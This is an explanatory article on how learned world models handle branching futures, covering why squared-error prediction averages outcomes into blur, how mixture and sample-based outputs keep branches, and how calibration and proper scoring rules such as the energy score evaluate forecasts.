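# How world models represent branching futures, and why predicting a single next frame averages them

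## What is a branching future, and what would a world model have to output to represent it?

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts future states or observations of an environment from past ones, often given an action. Roboticists use such models to test movements before a robot makes them, and developers of automated cars use them to forecast traffic. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding working models of the world in their minds. It also finds that researchers have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the term to almost any learned representation of an environment, and calls the kind that predicts change over time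 a "dynamics model". Dynamics models are the kind that have to deal with branching futures.

A future branches when the same known past is compatible with several clearly different outcomes. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait. A model that predicts what comes next needs a way to represent both possibilities, but the form of many models' output prevents this, however much data they learn from.

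### States, observations, actions and rollouts

Zhu takes the basic terms from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for acting on incomplete information. The state *s* is the full condition of the environment at one moment. In driving, it includes where every car is, how fast it is going, and where its driver means to go. An observation *o* is what the sensors deliver, such as a camera frame. The agent is the system that makes the decisions, and an action *a* is what it does. The history *h* is the record of observations and actions so far.

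When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability p(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent receives only an observation *o′* that depends on the new state, so its world model has to predict from the history *h*. An action-conditioned model approximates p(*o′* | *h*, *a*), the probability of the next observation given the history and the agent's next action. An unconditioned model leaves out the action and approximates p(*o′* | *h*). Ordinary video can train only an unconditioned model, because the actions weren't recorded.

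To predict more than one step ahead, a model needs a rollout, in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. In the robot experiments of *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (2016), the model received two images, along with the robot arm's starting position and future actions. It then predicted each further image from the one it had just produced. The predictions got worse with every step, as uncertainty about the future grew.

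### The fork in the road

A car nearing a fork in the road is about the simplest branching future. LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) pairs a picture *x* of a car approaching a fork with a picture *y* of the same car a few seconds later, on one of the branches. The branch can't be determined from *x*, so LeCun represents this binary choice with a latent variable *z*, an unobserved input that carries the information about the future that the past doesn't provide.

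Let *y* now stand only for the car's later position, −1 on the left branch and +1 on the right. Suppose that 70% of cars that look exactly like this one as they approach turn left and 30% turn right, so *y* is −1 with probability 0.7 and +1 with probability 0.3. A model with no further information about the car can do no better than report those two probabilities.

A distribution like this has two modes, or clusters of likely outcomes, which makes it multimodal. Here the word means having several peaks of probability, though elsewhere in AI it usually refers to systems that combine text, images and sound. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, use it for several predictions that are equally probable for one input, but the peaks can differ in probability, as they do at this fork.

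Real cars do not land on exact points, of course. Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, a forecasting model from the self-driving company Waymo, separate uncertainty about what a driver intends from uncertainty about how exactly the car will carry it out. Applied to the fork, their scheme gives

p(*y* | *x*) = 0.7 · N(−1, σ²) + 0.3 · N(+1, σ²),

where N is a bell curve around each branch and σ is its width. With a small σ there are two clean peaks. By the time σ reaches 1, half the distance between the branches, they have merged into one hump and the fork has gone. Chai and colleagues tried their model on an artificial three-way junction where they had set the probabilities of the left, middle and right paths to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It recovered both the probabilities and the spread around each path. That was a friendly test, because they had generated the data to match the model's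 own assumptions, but it does show that a network can learn branch probabilities when its output has a place to put them.

LeCun points out that a rollout with *k* possibilities at each step has *k*ᵗ trajectories after *t* steps. With two possibilities at each step, ten steps give 1,024.

### Why the past leaves the branch open

Often the information that determines which branch occurs already exists but is out of view. The driver already knows the destination, but no camera records it. Chai and colleagues treat this as basic to traffic, since road users cannot know each other's motivations. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver nearing an intersection, who may slow down in case another car ignores its stop sign. Parts of the scene can also be hidden, as when a lorry blocks the view of the barrier that closes the right-hand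 branch.

Other branches come from sensitivity to small differences. When a tyre meets the edge of an ice patch, a shift of one centimetre can change whether the car slides left or right. Even if the physics is deterministic, predicting the result would take measurements of unlimited precision. Finally, some branches come from true randomness, where even complete knowledge of the present would not determine the outcome.

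Zhu gives a formula that shows where each of these enters. Without the extra variable that Zhu uses for not knowing which environment one is in, it reads

p(*o′* | *h*, *a*) = ∫∫ p(*o′* | *s′*) · p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · p(*s* | *h*, *a*) d*s* d*s′*.

The last factor is the agent's belief about the present state, which includes its uncertainty about hidden intentions and hidden barriers. True randomness enters through the middle factor, the step from one state to the next, or through the first factor if the sensors are noisy. Sensitivity involves both the belief and the step between states, because the dynamics stretch a tiny spread in the belief into two distant outcomes. All of these causes can produce the same 0.7 and 0.3, so you can't identify the cause from the probabilities alone.

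A branching future is different from uncertainty that more data would remove. Suppose a model's training data contain only ten cars at this fork, five of which went left. The model may well put the probability of going left at 0.5. An estimate from 100 cars will typically be off by about 0.05, and one from 10,000 cars by about 0.005. With more data the estimate settles at the true value of 0.7, and no amount of similar footage will bring it to 1.

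The part that shrinks is usually called epistemic uncertainty, and the part that stays is called aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution perfectly, and adds that measuring more features can remove some of this supposedly irreducible uncertainty. For example, observing a turn signal would reduce the uncertainty at the fork.

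Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, conflicts with the common way of measuring it. In the proof's example, a hidden bit decides the label at one location, but all the training data come from another, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. A million more training examples leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, but one observation from the first location removes it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) likewise holds that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource.

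This seems right, and LeCun's list of seven sources of uncertainty shows why it is needed. He classes a partially observable world as aleatoric and sensors that give partial information as epistemic, but it is hard to say which of the two describes a driver whose plans no sensor can read. The fork's probabilities therefore need to be stated relative to a resource. Here, 0.7 and 0.3 are the probabilities that remain after unlimited footage of the same kind, with no new sensor.

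### Who is driving

If the agent itself is driving, its action is one of the model's inputs. The probability of −1 is close to 1 given "steer left" and close to 0 given "steer right". The fork disappears because the action supplies the information that *z* stood for. LeCun sees no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable. He also suggests giving an agent a separate model of its own body, perhaps with no latent variables, since the effect of a motor command is often predictable. Without the action as an input, the fork returns even for the agent's own driving, and Zhu notes that an unconditioned model averages over whatever behaviour the data contain.

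*Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (2018) reports this effect on videos of a robot arm pushing objects. When the models also received the arm's commands, the one built to represent several futures did only slightly better than its deterministic counterpart. The paper attributes this to the data being less random once the actions are known. The future can still be uncertain, however, and in the 2016 robot experiments the predictions blurred over time even though the model had every action.

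When another driver chooses the branch, the agent's action can change the odds but leaves the fork in place. If the agent's car blocks most of the left branch, the probability that the other driver goes left might drop from 0.7 to 0.4, so both branches remain possible. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes a model for questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes overriding one simulated car's accelerations with five seconds of constant braking, then letting a learned model predict the remaining vehicles. An automated car could compare its own candidate plans this way, but under each plan it would still be uncertain about whatever the other drivers have not yet revealed.

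### Five kinds of output

A model could represent the fork with different kinds of output. Several of these look alike when there is only one car, but their differences show when a second car is following the first to the same destination.

| Kind of output | One car | Two cars, the second following the first |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | one number | one pair of numbers |
| Marginal distribution | left 0.7, right 0.3 | left 0.7, right 0.3, for each car on its own |
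| Joint distribution | the same as the marginal | both left 0.7, both right 0.3, separating 0 |
| Sample | −1 or +1, drawn afresh each time | both left or both right, drawn afresh each time |
| Weighted alternatives | "left" with weight 0.7, "right" with weight 0.3 | "both left" with weight 0.7, "both right" with weight 0.3 |

A point predictor, also called a deterministic predictor, returns one value for each input. That value cannot represent a 0.7 probability of going left and a 0.3 probability of going right, and the usual training pushes it towards an average of the two outcomes.

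A marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one part of the future, and a joint distribution gives them for whole combinations. The marginals for the two cars are accurate, but they don't show that the cars always go the same way. Treating the cars as independent would give a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 that they separate, which never happens. The same problem can occur within a single image of one car. Suppose the car is in one patch of the image with probability 0.7 and in another with probability 0.3. Filling in the patches independently would produce two cars in 21% of images and no car in another 21%.

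*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this error can go unnoticed. One forecaster believes that a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads on each toss, independently of the others. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Their forecasts for any single toss are identical, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, and the second gives it 1 in 3. A score that evaluates each toss separately, without updating the forecasts on earlier results, can't distinguish between them.

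In traffic, the error produces forecasts that contain crashes nobody would cause. In *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) describe trajectories that are plausible for each car alone but put two vehicles in the middle of an intersection at the same moment. An automated car that plans around such a forecast may brake unnecessarily or do something worse. One fix they test combines the marginal futures of individual cars into joint ones. Six futures for each of eight cars make about 1.7 million combinations, so a search keeps only the most promising. It ranks them by multiplying the individual cars' confidence scores, with no penalty for collisions. Their other approaches train the model on whole scenes from the start.

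A sample is one possible outcome, drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. A single sample can look just like a point prediction, but over many draws, about seven in ten go left and the rest go right. A small set of samples can miss the less likely branch entirely. Five draws, for example, all go left about 17% of the time. Chai and colleagues raise this as a practical objection in safety-critical systems, asking how many samples it takes to know the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road.

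Their own model also returns a short list of outcomes with a probability for each. At the idealised fork, such a list contains everything the distribution does. On a real road, it leaves out the spread around each outcome and may miss other outcomes entirely.

### Output space and representation space

With any of the five kinds of output, a model can predict either the observations themselves, such as pixel values or words, or features that an encoder network computes from them. The first is called prediction in output space, and the second is called prediction in representation space. An encoder might turn a frame of a million pixels into a few hundred numbers that represent the cars but not the leaves on the trees.

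The choice between predicting pixels and predicting features is separate from the choice among the five. Zhu describes deterministic and probabilistic models in both spaces, and the survey *World Models* (2026) lists the two distinctions separately. For example, a pixel model can return samples, and a feature model can return a single point. If the features record which side the car is on, the fork remains in representation space as two separate points with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a point predictor still can't return both. If the encoder discards the side, the fork disappears, but the features no longer show where the car went. LeCun's proposal for predicting features, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), keeps the latent variable *z* to represent this fork.

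## Why does a model with a single output average the branches?

A point predictor must return a single number for the fork, and the loss used in training determines which number. A loss measures how far the model's predictions were from what happened, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The most common loss is squared error, and the prediction that minimizes it over many cars is the mean of their positions, even if no car ever goes there.

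### Squared error gives the mean

Call the prediction ŷ. Since 70% of cars go to −1 and 30% to +1, the expected squared error is

0.7(ŷ + 1)² + 0.3(ŷ − 1)² = ŷ² + 0.8ŷ + 1.

The expected error is lowest at ŷ = −0.4, where the slope of this curve, 2ŷ + 0.8, is zero. There is no road at that point, but predicting it gives an expected error of only 0.84. Always predicting the left road gives an expected error of 1.2, because the error is 0 for 70% of cars but 4 for the rest.

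The same holds for any distribution. Let *m* be the conditional mean, which is the average of all outcomes weighted by their probabilities given the past *x*. Write *y* − ŷ as (*y* − *m*) + (*m* − ŷ), square it and take the expectation. The cross term contains E[*y* − *m* | *x*], which is zero because outcomes deviate from their own mean by zero on average. This leaves

E[(*y* − ŷ)² | *x*] = E[(*y* − *m*)² | *x*] + (*m* − ŷ)².

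The first term is the variance of the outcomes, which doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is zero only when ŷ equals *m*. At the fork the variance is 0.84, and moving the prediction from −0.4 to −1 adds 0.6² = 0.36, which raises the expected squared error to 1.2. Other losses are also minimized by predicting the mean, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) identifies the whole family, known as Bregman functions.

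For an image, squared error is a sum over pixels, so the best frame sets each pixel to its mean across the possible futures. The result shows two see-through cars, one on the left road at 70% strength and one on the right at 30%, rather than a single car at −0.4. When many possible positions are close together, the faint copies overlap and form a blur.

In *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017), Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial videos in which a coloured shape starts at the centre and moves in one of eight directions, chosen at random. They took the deterministic model from the 2016 robot experiments, trained it with squared error and gave it only the first frame. It predicted the average of all eight movements.

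### More data and larger models

Bishop (1994) showed in *Mixture Density Networks* that a model with a single output learns the conditional mean even with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any function. More data only makes the estimates of the mean and the branch probabilities more precise. Longer training and more parameters can only reduce the second term of the formula, the output's distance from the mean.

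Bishop's example was a robot arm with two joints, which can reach many target positions with its elbow either up or down. The network had to predict the joint angles from the target position. He trained networks with 5 to 30 hidden units, and all performed about equally well. Where both poses were possible, they returned the average of the two, a straight arm, which put the hand at the outer edge of its reach instead of at the target. A network that could represent both poses had about a tenth of the positioning error.

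However, making a model larger does help with some kinds of blur. In *High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Villegas, Pathak and colleagues compared video models of different sizes by Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated videos differ from those of real ones. Enlarging their deterministic recurrent model reduced this distance from 206 to 100 on videos of a robot arm handling towels, and from 2,503 to 1,159 on driving videos. Human raters preferred the larger model's towel videos 90% of the time.

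This is compatible with the derivation. A small model can't extract all the information in the past frames, so it averages over differences that a larger model could resolve. The larger model still has to average over whatever the past frames don't determine. Villegas and colleagues conclude that models with a random component do better, especially under uncertainty. Their largest such model scored better on the towels (94 against 100) and on people moving around a room (430 against 459), but slightly worse on driving (1,217 against 1,159).

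### Absolute error gives the median

All of the models in that comparison used absolute error, which is a common replacement for squared error. At the fork, the expected absolute error of a prediction between the roads is

0.7(ŷ + 1) + 0.3(1 − ŷ) = 1 + 0.4ŷ,

which is lowest at ŷ = −1, where it is 0.6. In general, moving a prediction slightly to the right increases the error for every outcome on its left and reduces it for every outcome on its right. The best place is where the two sides have equal probability, which is the median.

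The predicted car is now on a real road, but the prediction no longer includes the right branch. The output would be −1 whether the probability of going left was 0.51 or 0.99.

If the two roads are equally likely, every point from one to the other has the same expected absolute error. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) proves that the midpoint is optimal in this case, and concludes that absolute error averages the futures just as squared error does. That conclusion is too strong, because each road is also optimal, and any small imbalance in the probabilities makes the more likely road the only optimum.

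The median is less safe for images than it looks here. As *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks* (2017) points out, these losses give the average or median of each dimension separately, and the combination is often not a valid outcome. Suppose the road splits three ways, with each branch equally likely. Each pixel where the car could appear shows the car in one third of the futures and empty road in the other two thirds, so its median is empty road. The predicted frame is therefore sharp but has no car in it.

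### A single Gaussian reports the spread but not the branches

Instead of one number, a model can return the centre μ and width σ of a bell curve, or Gaussian. The usual way to train it is to maximise the probability that the curve gives to the observed outcomes. This is the same as minimising

ln σ + E[(*y* − μ)² | *x*] / (2σ²),

apart from a constant. Whatever σ is, μ matters only through the expected squared error, so the best μ is again −0.4. The best σ² is then the variance, 0.84, which makes σ about 0.92.

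This model shows that the car's position is uncertain, but not that there are two roads. Its curve peaks between them, where the density is 24% higher than at the left road and over three times as high as at the right one. It puts about 57% of the probability between −0.8 and +0.8, where no car goes if the roads are narrow.

*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) measured this error in a controlled experiment with two branches of known probability, using energy distance, which is zero when the predicted and true distributions are the same. A point prediction scored 0.87, a single Gaussian scored 0.19, and a model with two Gaussians scored 0.002. The two-Gaussian model was slightly larger, but enlarging the single-Gaussian model to match left its score at 0.19.

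### The classic experiment on real video

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun compared several losses on real video in *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error* (2015). They trained a network on small patches of sports clips, selected for having enough movement. The network received four frames and predicted the next one, then a second by rollout. The test set was 378 clips of people performing actions. They scored only the moving areas, because copying the previous frame is enough to predict a still background correctly.

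Besides squared and absolute error, they tested two losses meant to produce sharper images. Gradient difference loss penalises soft edges by comparing the contrast between neighbouring pixels in the predicted and real frames. Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real continuations from generated ones. The predictor learns to produce frames that the discriminator misclassifies as real, while a squared-error term keeps those frames close to the real ones.

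Higher is better for all three measures in the table. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a logarithmic measure of squared error, and a rise of 3 means about half the squared error. SSIM (structural similarity) has a maximum of 1. The sharpness score compares the edges in the predicted frame with those in the real one.

| Method | First frame: PSNR / SSIM / sharpness | Second frame: PSNR / SSIM / sharpness |
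|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 / 0.86 / 24.7 | 22.5 / 0.81 / 24.2 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 / 0.88 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 0.83 / 24.3 |
| Gradient difference + absolute error | 29.4 / 0.90 / 25.0 | 24.9 / 0.84 / 24.4 |
| The same, with extra training on larger patches | 29.9 / 0.90 / 25.0 | 26.4 / 0.87 / 24.5 |
| Adversarial + squared error, with extra training | 30.6 / 0.89 / 25.2 | 26.1 / 0.85 / 24.2 |
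| Adversarial + gradient difference, with extra training | 31.5 / 0.91 / 25.4 | 28.0 / 0.87 / 25.1 |
| Copying the last real frame | 28.6 / 0.89 / 24.6 | 26.3 / 0.87 / 24.2 |
| Continuing the motion of each pixel (optical flow) | 31.6 / 0.93 / 25.3 | 28.2 / 0.90 / 24.7 |

Every alternative beat squared error on the first frame, and the best learned model in the table combined adversarial training with gradient difference. Some of its lead came from extra training that the squared-error and absolute-error models didn't get. Continuing each pixel's motion did about as well as this model.

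The model trained on squared error had the worst PSNR, even though PSNR measures squared error, and it did worse than copying the last frame. Mathieu and colleagues note that this is odd. The conditional mean has a lower expected squared error than any other prediction from the same input, including a copy of the last frame, so this model can't have been close to the conditional mean on the test clips. The switch from sports patches to a different set of videos may explain some of the error, but part of the blur probably came from a poor fit, as it did in the smaller models of Villegas and colleagues. The videos with eight directions are clearer evidence of averaging.

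LeCun still cites the experiment in his April 2026 lecture slides, also titled *World Models*, under the heading "Generative Prediction at the Pixel Level is Blurry". The paper itself, however, attributes the blur to the loss. It shows that if a pixel has two equally likely values, minimizing squared error leads to a prediction halfway between them.

### A sharp frame can still leave out a branch

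Adversarial training should in theory prevent this averaging. If a frame has two possible continuations, the discriminator can easily learn to recognise their average as fake, because the average never occurs in real video. If the predictor produced either real continuation instead, its output would be much harder to recognise as fake.

But Mathieu and colleagues' predictor still returned one frame for each input. They tried adding random noise to the input, which could have let the predictor produce different futures on different runs, and saw no difference. At the fork, such a model might produce a crisp picture of a car on the left road every time. The discriminator could in principle learn that frames with the car on the right road are always real, but a predictor whose output doesn't vary with the noise can respond only by moving every car to the right.

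Adversarial networks that do use noise also tend to produce only some of the possible outcomes, a problem known as mode collapse. Babaeizadeh and colleagues note that this is a particular problem when the output depends on an input, as it does in video prediction.

A prediction can get sharper while getting worse overall. When Mathieu and colleagues ran a deblurring algorithm on finished predictions, the sharpness scores went up but similarity to the real frames went down, often because the sharpened outlines were in the wrong places.

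### Averaging over longer rollouts

The further ahead a model predicts, the more futures it has to average. Suppose the road keeps forking, with a 0.7 probability of the car going left each time, and the branches never rejoin. After one fork, the mean frame shows the car on the most likely path at 70% strength. After ten forks, it shows the car on the most likely path at 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and the rest is spread over 1,023 other paths. The pixel-by-pixel median no longer shows the car after two forks, because even the most likely path then has a probability of 0.49, which is less than half.

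In *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, Brolly (2026) proves a general version of this for chaotic systems that gradually lose all trace of their starting state. As the forecast reaches further ahead, the conditional mean approaches the system's long-run average, so the best squared-error forecast of the weather on a distant date is the climate average. Brolly also shows that squared error penalises any randomness in a model's predictions, and that other losses comparing one forecast with one outcome lead to the same kind of collapse.

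Training a model on long rollouts can therefore make its predictions smoother at every step, since the same parameters produce the early and late predictions. In Brolly's simulations of turbulence, deterministic models trained over several steps lost natural variability, but those trained on single steps often became unstable.

Many successful deterministic AI weather models also behave like low-pass filters, which keep large patterns and remove fine detail, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that its sharper individual forecasts score worse on measured skill at long range, where limited predictability "benefits blurry predictions". This happens for the same reason as in the fork example, where a model that samples left and right with exactly the correct probabilities has an expected squared error of 1.68, twice that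 of always predicting −0.4.

Using an averaged prediction as the next input can make the next prediction wrong. The correct mean one step later is the average of what follows from −1 and what follows from +1. The rollout instead computes what follows from −0.4, which is guaranteed to give the same answer only if the dynamics are linear. No training car was ever at −0.4, so the data don't determine what the model should predict from there. *FutureWorld* (2026) splits squared error into the same two terms, and adds that the split doesn't show that errors will shrink when the inputs are themselves generated.

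In Mathieu and colleagues' experiment, the squared-error model's PSNR fell by 5.1 dB from the first predicted frame to the second, meaning its squared error roughly tripled. PSNR fell by only 2.3 dB when the prediction was a copy of the last real frame. Adversarial training kept longer rollouts sharp and realistic, but they soon looked nothing like what happened.

Short time steps can hide the averaging. A thirtieth of a second after a driver starts to turn, the left and right futures may differ by only a centimetre, so their average predicts the next frame well. But the averaged frame shows a much weaker turn than either real future. When the model receives it as input, little evidence remains of which way the car is turning, and the rollout may continue straight on between the roads. A model that gets a new camera frame at every step can avoid this, because each real frame shows more of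 the turn.

### When a single prediction is enough

A point prediction works well when one outcome is much more likely than the others. If 99% of cars went left, the mean would be −0.98, only 1% of the way from the left road to the right one. Whether it is safe to ignore the cars that go right depends on what happens to them. A smaller majority helps much less. When Huang changed the odds so that one branch had a probability of about 0.88 for a typical input, the single Gaussian's error fell only from 0.19 to about 0.16.

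A single Gaussian also works when the outcomes are close together. Huang tested pairs of branches at different distances, with a spread of 0.12 around each branch. With that spread, two equal peaks merge into one at distances below 0.24. At distances of 0.1 and 0.2, the single Gaussian was as accurate as the model with two Gaussians. At 0.5 its error was about six times as large, and at 2.5 it was almost ninety times as large.

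Short-range forecasts often meet this condition, because possible futures take time to diverge. Porcher and colleagues note that deterministic predictions can be accurate over short horizons. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) finds that pixel-by-pixel losses give roughly accurate results on videos that are easy to predict.

Sometimes the average is what someone needs. A traffic planner estimating how many of the next 1,000 cars will take the left road needs the expected number, 700, rather than the path of any particular car. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* recommends telling forecasters in advance either which loss will be used to score their forecasts or which summary to report, such as the mean or the median.

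## How can one tell whether a model has kept the branches?

A recorded video shows only one of the futures that were possible. If a model gives the left branch a probability of 0.7 and the car goes right, that video alone can't show whether the forecast was good. Baumann, Wiese and colleagues therefore argue in *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* that a test of motion prediction has to assess the predicted distribution instead of a point estimate. Their benchmark contains 95 real videos from static cameras. They limited how complex the plausible motion could be, because one observed outcome is weak evidence about a complicated distribution.

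Many tests still compare one predicted frame with the recorded one, and a model can do well on them by averaging.

### Squared error and PSNR

At the fork, a model that draws from the true probabilities has an expected squared error of 1.68, twice the 0.84 it would have if it always predicted the mean, −0.4. The drawn road differs from the real car's road with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the squared distance between the roads is 4. The same factor of two applies to any distribution, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance.

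On PSNR, a model with a perfect distribution therefore scores about 3 decibels (dB) lower than one that always outputs the mean. Averaging its samples recovers most of this difference. The mean of *N* samples has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/*N*) times the variance, so averaging 20 samples should gain about 2.8 dB.

The 1X World Model Challenge, a 2025 competition, uses recordings from a humanoid robot. In its sampling track, a model receives 17 frames along with the robot's past and future joint states, and has to generate the frame two seconds later. PSNR determines the ranking. In *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids*, the winners (Mereu, Scannell and colleagues, 2025) adapted a video generator that can produce a different sample on each run, then averaged the samples. The table also gives Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated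 images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Samples averaged | PSNR, validation | PSNR, test | FID, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.63 | 21.05 | 40 |
| 5 | 24.52 | 22.11 | 71 |
| 20 | 24.88 | 22.42 | 91 |

On the validation set, averaging 20 samples gained 2.25 dB, close to the 2.8 dB expected of a perfect sampler. The difference may come from errors that all the samples share, which averaging can't remove. The averaged images were much less realistic, and Mereu and colleagues report that they blurred mainly where there was a lot of motion, such as around the robot's arms.

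Averaging samples also affected the ranking. The runner-up scored 21.56 on the test set, higher than a single sample from this model but lower than the average of 20. The winning submission scored 23.00, also with 20 samples, after extra training on the validation data. In earlier work, blurring the output and adjusting its distribution of pixel values had together raised PSNR by 1.2 dB. The team says it is still an open question which way of producing predictions would best serve a robot's decisions.

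### Best-of-N error

A common alternative is to draw *N* futures and count only the error of the one closest to what happened. This avoids penalizing a model for showing other branches, but it also leaves implausible futures unpenalized. The table compares five forecasts for the fork. The last column gives the energy score, which is explained below. Lower is better throughout.

| Forecast | Squared error of one draw | Squared error, best of five | Energy score |
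|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.68 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Equal probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Always left | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Always the average, −0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One of five points spaced evenly from −1 to +1 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.60 |

For the last row, the best-of-five score uses each of the five points once. Two of them are on the roads, so the error is always zero, even though the other three put a car where there is no road. The model with equal probabilities also beats the true forecast because it gives too much probability to the right branch, so all five draws are less likely to miss that branch. Best-of-N error can therefore show that a model never produces a branch, but not whether the branch has the correct probability.

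### Precision, recall and distribution distances

A tester who has a list of every possible future can measure a model's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's samples that match a future on the list. Recall is the share of listed futures that at least one sample matches, so it measures mode coverage. At the fork, a model that always predicts "left" has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, while a model that predicts the average scores zero on both.

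Such a list usually requires a simulator or an artificial world, like the videos in which Babaeizadeh and colleagues let a shape move in one of eight directions. No such list exists for real traffic. Precision and recall also don't measure whether the model's probabilities are right. With five draws, for example, the equal-probability model has a higher expected recall (0.97) than the true forecast (0.91).

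Fréchet Video Distance compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones, so a model can score well even if its forecasts for each particular past are wrong. Suppose 30% of cars are red, and 70% of cars turn left regardless of colour. A model that sends every red car right and every other car left would match the overall proportions while predicting only one future for each car. The distance can reflect this error only if the features it compares capture the false link between colour and direction.

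### Calibration

A model's branch probabilities are calibrated if, among all the cars to which it gives a 0.7 probability of going left, 70% do go left. Checking this takes many cases but only one outcome for each. A calibrated forecast can still leave out useful information. Suppose 70% of cars go left and turn signals reveal which ones. A model that always gives 0.7 is calibrated, but so is one that uses the signals to give each car a probability of 1 or 0.

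Weather forecasters check calibration using ensembles, sets of sampled forecasts for the same period. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes two common tools. The spread–skill ratio divides the typical spread of the samples by the typical error of their mean. It should be 1, and a lower value indicates overconfidence. A rank histogram records where the real value falls among the samples sorted by size, and it should be flat over many forecasts. A U shape means that the real value too often falls near or beyond the most extreme samples.

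The ratio can't show that a fork is missing. The single Gaussian from the previous section, centred at −0.4 with a width of 0.92, has a perfect ratio of 1 because its width equals the typical error of its mean. A rank histogram would show the problem as two spikes, because real cars would always land near the 26th or the 94th percentile of the Gaussian's samples.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a forecast distribution with the one outcome that occurred. It is proper if, on average over outcomes, no forecast scores better than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition in terms of expected loss.

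Squared error on a random draw from the forecast is not a proper score, because forecasting only the average gives an expected error of 0.84, while forecasting the true distribution gives 1.68. Squared error on the forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with a mean of −0.4 gets the same score as the true distribution.

The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, is strictly proper. The other track of the 1X challenge uses a version of it, cross-entropy, on tokens that encode video. But this score requires a model that can state the probability of a given outcome, and many video models only produce samples. The energy score works with samples alone:

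ES(*Q*, *y*) = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X′*|.

Here *Q* is the forecast, *y* is the outcome, and *X* and *X′* are independent draws from *Q*. The distance term, E|*X* − *y*|, is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The spread term, ½ E|*X* − *X′*|, is half the average distance between two draws.

For the true forecast, a draw is on the wrong road with probability 0.42, and the roads are 2 apart, so the distance term is 0.84 on average. Two draws also differ with probability 0.42, which makes the spread term 0.42 and the score 0.84 − 0.42 = 0.42. "Always left" has no spread, so its score is its average distance from the outcome, 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. The average also has no spread, and it scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.84. The single Gaussian scores about 0.54, which is better than either point prediction but worse than even a two-road forecast with the wrong probabilities, 0.5 and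 0.5.

If a forecast gives the right branch probability *q* and the left branch the rest, its expected score is

0.42 + 2(*q* − 0.3)²,

which is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.3.

The distance term rewards predictions close to what happens, but on its own it is lowest for the median forecast, "always left". The spread term offsets the extra distance that comes from predicting more than one branch. With a factor of one half, the best two-road forecast gives the right-hand branch its true probability, 0.3. A factor of a quarter would lower that forecast to 0.1, and a factor of 1 would raise it to 0.4.

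This would not work with squared distances. The spread term would then equal the variance of the draws and cancel the same variance in the distance term, leaving only the squared error of the mean.

For a single number, the energy score is the same as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the standard measure in weather forecasting. The energy score can also evaluate several quantities together. In the earlier example of two cars that always take the same road, the true forecast and one that treats the cars as independent both score 0.42 for each car. When the energy score is computed for the pair, using straight-line distances between pairs of positions, the true forecast scores 0.59 and the independent one scores 0.70.

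### Training on the score

A model can also learn by minimising such a score, but it needs a random input to give different outputs for the same past. Without one, the spread term is zero and CRPS becomes absolute error, as *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) points out.

Several weather models use only two draws for each training example. With two draws *x*₁ and *x*₂, the estimate of CRPS is

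½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*| − |*x*₁ − *x*₂|).

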